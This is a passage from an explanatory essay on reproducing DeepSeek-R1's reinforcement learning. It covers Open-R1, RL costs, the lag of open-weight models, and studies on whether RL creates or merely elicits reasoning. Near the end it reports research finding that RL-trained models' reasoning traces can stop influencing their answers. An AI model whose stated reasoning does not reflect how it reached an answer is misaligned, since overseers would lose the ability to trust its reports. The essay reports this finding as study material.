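How much of the gap between 50.8 and 55.5 could be chance depends on how many responses per question DeepSeek averaged. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. Averaging 64 runs, as Hugging Face did, reduces that to about 1.1 points, while averaging four reduces it only to about 4.6. DeepSeek said it used between 4 and 64 responses per question but didn't give the number for each test. The gap is about one standard deviation of the difference if DeepSeek used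 four, and nearly three if it used 64. More runs also wouldn't change the fact that AIME's 30 questions are a small sample of mathematics.

Open-R1 appears never to have finished steps 2 and 3. Hugging Face did publish code for GRPO training and programs that check answers to coding problems, so other people could run RL on small models. But in May 2026, a year after step 1, the project page still listed no later milestone. Open-R1 had reproduced R1's distilled models and their data, but not the RL that made R1 a useful model to distill from.

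### Why distillation came first

Lambert had more or less predicted this in Interconnects. He wrote that most researchers, if not all, would skip training a model like R1-Zero because they didn't need to. They could get reasoning traces from R1 itself, and DeepSeek's licence allowed people to train on R1's outputs.

Distillation is also much simpler to run. The developer collects the traces once, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes a model on the rest. In RL, the software must keep alternating between generating text, checking it and updating the model, often with several models in memory. Open-R1 needed only 350,000 traces, compared with the 5.3 million answers used in R1-Zero's training.

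DeepSeek's researchers had compared distillation and RL directly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, while their distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%. They concluded that distillation into small models works very well, whereas training small models with large-scale RL takes enormous computing power and may still produce worse results.

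That result is enough reason for a team with a small model and a limited budget to try distillation first. It doesn't show that distillation is better overall, because the distilled model's 72.6% depends on the RL that DeepSeek had already done on the much larger model. The researchers added that going "beyond the boundaries of intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

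### What the RL cost, and what it costs now

R1's RL was surprisingly cheap. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in the version of their paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. This covers about 147,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each, of which about 101,000 went to R1-Zero. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at the same rate, 19 times the cost of turning it into R1. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

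DeepSeek had published the base model's weights, so in principle another team could have repeated the R1-Zero run for about $200,000 in GPU rental. This is much more than TinyZero's $30, but affordable for a company. The missing data and software were probably bigger obstacles for Open-R1 than the cost. The project also had less reason to continue once other companies had released strong open-weight reasoning models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 in April 2025.

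The leading companies now use far more of their computing power for RL. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell on 20 November, Lambert (2026) showed estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Pretraining falls from 67% of their computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while RL and other post-training (everything after pretraining) rises from 5% to 55%. These are shares of everything the companies run, including experiments, so they aren't directly comparable with the cost of one DeepSeek model.

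One reason is that the tasks have become longer. Lambert's talk included figures from Microsoft AI for a million training attempts in one day of a recent run. The median attempt took 7 minutes and one turn for a mathematics or science problem, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task, because the model has to edit files, run programs and respond to the results. Many newer tasks also have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers pay for another language model to grade the attempts.

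The recipes have changed too. Lambert describes a method that several developers adopted in 2026, starting with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. They use both SFT and RL to train a specialist model for each subject, then distil the specialists into one final model. During distillation, the final model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' assessments of them. A team that wanted to reproduce such a model from scratch would have to train the specialists first.

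In January 2025, Lambert stressed how easily recipes spread. By November 2026, he was concerned that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it required. He compared this to pretraining at the start of 2023. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that post-training had gone from a fairly lightweight process to the main driver of frontier progress in 18 months. Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on post-training and would benefit if funders agreed with him, but his two views are compatible because a published recipe is little use to a team that lacks the resources to follow it.

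Data from Anthropic support the idea that RL has become a major source of progress. If RL added little, models with the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any RL, should have about the same ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three Claude models with almost identical losses. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

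The difference is larger at OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3, a successor to o1, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. Lorica attributes much of o3's advantage to RL. The evidence isn't perfect, because the index scores came from tests with different settings, and o3 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. But a 22-point gap is large for two models about equally good at predicting text.

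Kaplan also credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to Radar Digital, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new records. An open project might therefore lack both computing power and improvements that the leading companies haven't published.

### Fully open models since Open-R1

Even a complete Open-R1 would have depended on some closed work. Its distilled model was a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning traces, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published all of the training data for their models. Tülu 3 had the same limitation because it started from Meta's Llama.

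Ai2 went further in November 2025 with Olmo 3, which Lambert (2026) lists in *Open Language Models* as a reasoning model with open weights, data and code. Ai2 built the base model itself, so outsiders can examine the whole process from pretraining to RL. It released reasoning versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and also trained the 7B base model directly with RL. This is the closest open counterpart to steps 2 and 3 of Hugging Face's plan, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the larger Olmo model. If an Olmo model seems to learn a skill during RL, researchers can search its pretraining data to see whether the skill was already there, which they could not do with Qwen.

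Work of this kind has continued, with Lambert's Cornell talk listing Olmo Hybrid in March 2026 and several other post-training projects between June and September. But fully open models are still unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can download the weights of most models called open but cannot repeat the training.

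### How far behind are open-weight models?

Companies that release only weights have kept much closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures their lag in days. The count for each open-weight model starts when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and ends when the open-weight model's weights became public.

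| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

R1's 130-day lag goes back to the release of o1-preview, so on this index DeepSeek had at most caught up with OpenAI's early version of o1.

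On 3 December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model available that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer.

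Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

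The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to familiar questions, or at least to familiar kinds of question. In a mid-2026 post summarised by 4o4-ai, Lambert said that open-model developers were very good at keeping pace on established tests, but that closed models tended to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

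He was nevertheless surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers had for training and research. This observation and his worry about access probably concern different groups, which would explain the apparent conflict between them. Moonshot and DeepSeek are large companies that can pay for RL at scale, whereas most academic groups and non-profits can't. If so, the method could keep spreading among companies while fewer people outside them can reproduce it.

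In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert did suggest one way the closed companies might pull ahead, which is to use RL directly on feedback from their users. A company that only publishes weights doesn't see most of the conversations people have with its model, so it would have much less feedback to train on.

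## Was the reasoning ability already in the base model?

The s1 team suggested that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had only activated an ability their model already had. People made the same argument about short RL runs. The argument is that so little training can hardly teach a model to reason, so it must be drawing out an ability learned in pretraining.

It is plausible that the base model already had the reasoning ability, but the low cost of training doesn't prove it. A short run might teach a model to combine skills that it had only used separately, which could let it solve new problems. A more direct test is whether the trained model solves anything that its base model can't.

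### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that fails a problem once might solve it on the fiftieth try. Pass@k accounts for this by counting the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that it fails a given problem 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%. RL then produces a model that solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. This model's pass@1 is 45%, but its pass@256 is only 50%, and the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

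Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B to versions that other groups had trained with RL. On six mathematics tests, the RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Coding and visual reasoning tests gave similar results, though most of the starting models in those tests had already been tuned to follow instructions.

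The RL-trained models also solved almost no new problems. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the starting model also solved 19 of them.

Yue and colleagues then ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B and tracked both measures, using problems from a collection called Omni-MATH.

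| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The paper is best known for claiming that RL narrows what a model can solve, but after 150 steps the drop on new problems is only 0.8 points, or about 7 problems out of 821. With three of the five other RL algorithms the team tried, the trained model matched or slightly beat the base model. The narrowing is much clearer by step 450, when the gap is 5.2 points. Part of that gap comes from the trained model's less varied answers, but the base model stayed ahead even when the team sampled the trained model more randomly to compensate. So the evidence is stronger that these runs didn't expand what the model could solve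 than that RL shrinks it in general.

Distillation gave a different result. R1's distilled 7B model beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning patterns the student lacked. But the distilled model learned from about 800,000 examples, so we can't infer from this result whether s1's 1,000 were enough to add anything.

The answer also depends on what counts as having an ability. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. They sensibly chose values of k that are practical to run, but a model that solves a problem 2% of the time is still of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Raising that rate to 90% is a large practical gain, even if the model can't solve any new problems.

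### Training on random rewards

If RL mostly draws out existing behaviour, the reward might not need to be very informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
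|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some guidance, because many wrong answers come from mostly sound working and the model still had to state an answer that the checker could read. Random rewards don't provide even that much guidance. In Llama and OLMo models, the uninformative rewards usually left scores unchanged or lowered them.

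The team traced much of the effect to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the scores of all the Llama and OLMo models tested.

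Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour some outputs, such as code, because of clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes upward but still allows pushes downward. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping does the reverse. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so clipping tends to return a token to its old probability.

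In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which this balance fails. A token with a probability of 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so only the upward correction ever applies to it. Over many updates, text the model was already very likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python, becomes even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance. This supports their explanation, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping provides no useful learning signal and only makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in a Llama model and in QwQ, another model from Alibaba, so the effect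 may not be limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

When Shao and colleagues revised *Spurious Rewards* in February 2026, they kept the figures of 21.4 and 29.1 points but changed the interpretation. In 2025 they had left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract, they propose clipping as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The revised version appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

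In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert called the results "strong endorsements of the Elicitation Theory of post-training", the view that post-training extracts useful behaviours from the pretrained model. He had long suspected that much of the small-scale open work on RLVR was partly about formatting. But he expected larger RL runs to teach new behaviours, and said OpenAI's o3 was already searching for information in ways he had never seen from a language model.

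### Low baselines and familiar questions

A gain of 21.4 points also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than Alibaba or independent testers had measured for the same models. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the original model did when tested properly. The low starting scores usually came from an unsuitable prompt, a token limit that was too low, or software that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

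Other evidence supports them. Liu and colleagues had already shown that a bad template could reduce a Qwen model's score to zero. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the same model's apparent gains from RL mostly restored the score it could already reach without the chat template.

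Their other concern was that the model had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the questions exactly on a test released in May 2025, after the model came out. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions, were in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorisation, and tries to identify the layers of the network through which random rewards trigger it.

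To get around the problem, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the Qwen model on those. Correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model. Random rewards were unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer quickly ruined the model. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

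On the new arithmetic problems, Qwen trained by RL with correct rewards also did better than the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Wu and colleagues think RL helped the model apply its accurate single-step arithmetic across many steps. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time would complete the whole calculation about 0.1% of the time. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would succeed about 60% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

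This is evidence against a strict limit set by the base model, but it isn't decisive. Sixteen samples is far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't exceed its own best-of-16 score even when trained with correct rewards.

Contamination also weakens Yue and colleagues' evidence from the older mathematics tests. A base model that has seen a question may recall the answer in at least one of 256 attempts, which pass@k counts as a success. Lucky answers are less likely in their coding results because a program must pass every test.

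### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Lucky guesses are a problem for pass@k on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues read some of the traces themselves to check whether the reasoning was valid. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. This is good evidence that the base model sometimes solves hard problems through valid reasoning, but the AIME sample is very small.

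Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, an older competition set, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

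They also explain why a reward based only on the final answer might still improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's answers use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the rest use faulty reasoning and are right 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34. Under GRPO, an answer with sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.18, and one with faulty reasoning gets about −0.51. RL therefore reinforces sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This shows how sound reasoning becomes more common, but it doesn't show that RL creates reasoning the base model lacked.

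The AIME 2025 results are the best evidence here that RL does more than make known answers easier to find, but they depend on the judge. There were too many traces for people to read, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to check each one several times, and inspected some of its verdicts by hand. The ranking stayed the same whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all. But the judge might still mark a base model's untidy working more harshly than the neater traces of a model trained with RL.

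More accurate answers don't always come from better reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each trace short at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

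RL improved accuracy overall, but it reduced the trace's influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the trace alone. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. Countdown, the game TinyZero used, was among the tasks where the trace became more important, so TinyZero's visible searching probably helped it find the answers. For many other tasks, a higher score after RL isn't evidence that the model has learned to reason better.

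### Longer runs and larger models

Yue and colleagues' own RL run used about 460,000 answers (450 steps with 1,024 answers each), while R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

NVIDIA's ProRL project, published in May 2025, tested longer training because its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of tasks and stopped before the model had explored enough. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after RL but also some loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 model, whose developers reported significant improvements in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent coding problems. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL cannot take a model beyond the base model's ability.

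NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains from longer training shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, has the model write more answers to each question during training. Yue and colleagues had found that raising the number of answers from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high k, although the base model still scored higher.

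It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. The random-reward result is mainly about Qwen2.5 and shouldn't be used to predict how other models behave. The finding that base models overtake RL-trained ones at high k comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly after short RL runs on problems with a single final answer. The finding that traces can lose their influence comes from even smaller models. Lambert guessed in 2025 that post-training had used 1–3% of o1's total compute and perhaps 10% or a little more of o3's, which would already make o3's training very different from the academic experiments.

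The gap in scores between GPT-4o and o3, which have similar pretraining loss, doesn't answer the question either, because GPT-4o might have solved the same problems with several hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might go further beyond their pretraining if they could act in an environment over many turns and learn from the results. Leading companies now train models this way on software tasks, but the experiments on competition mathematics don't test this kind of RL.
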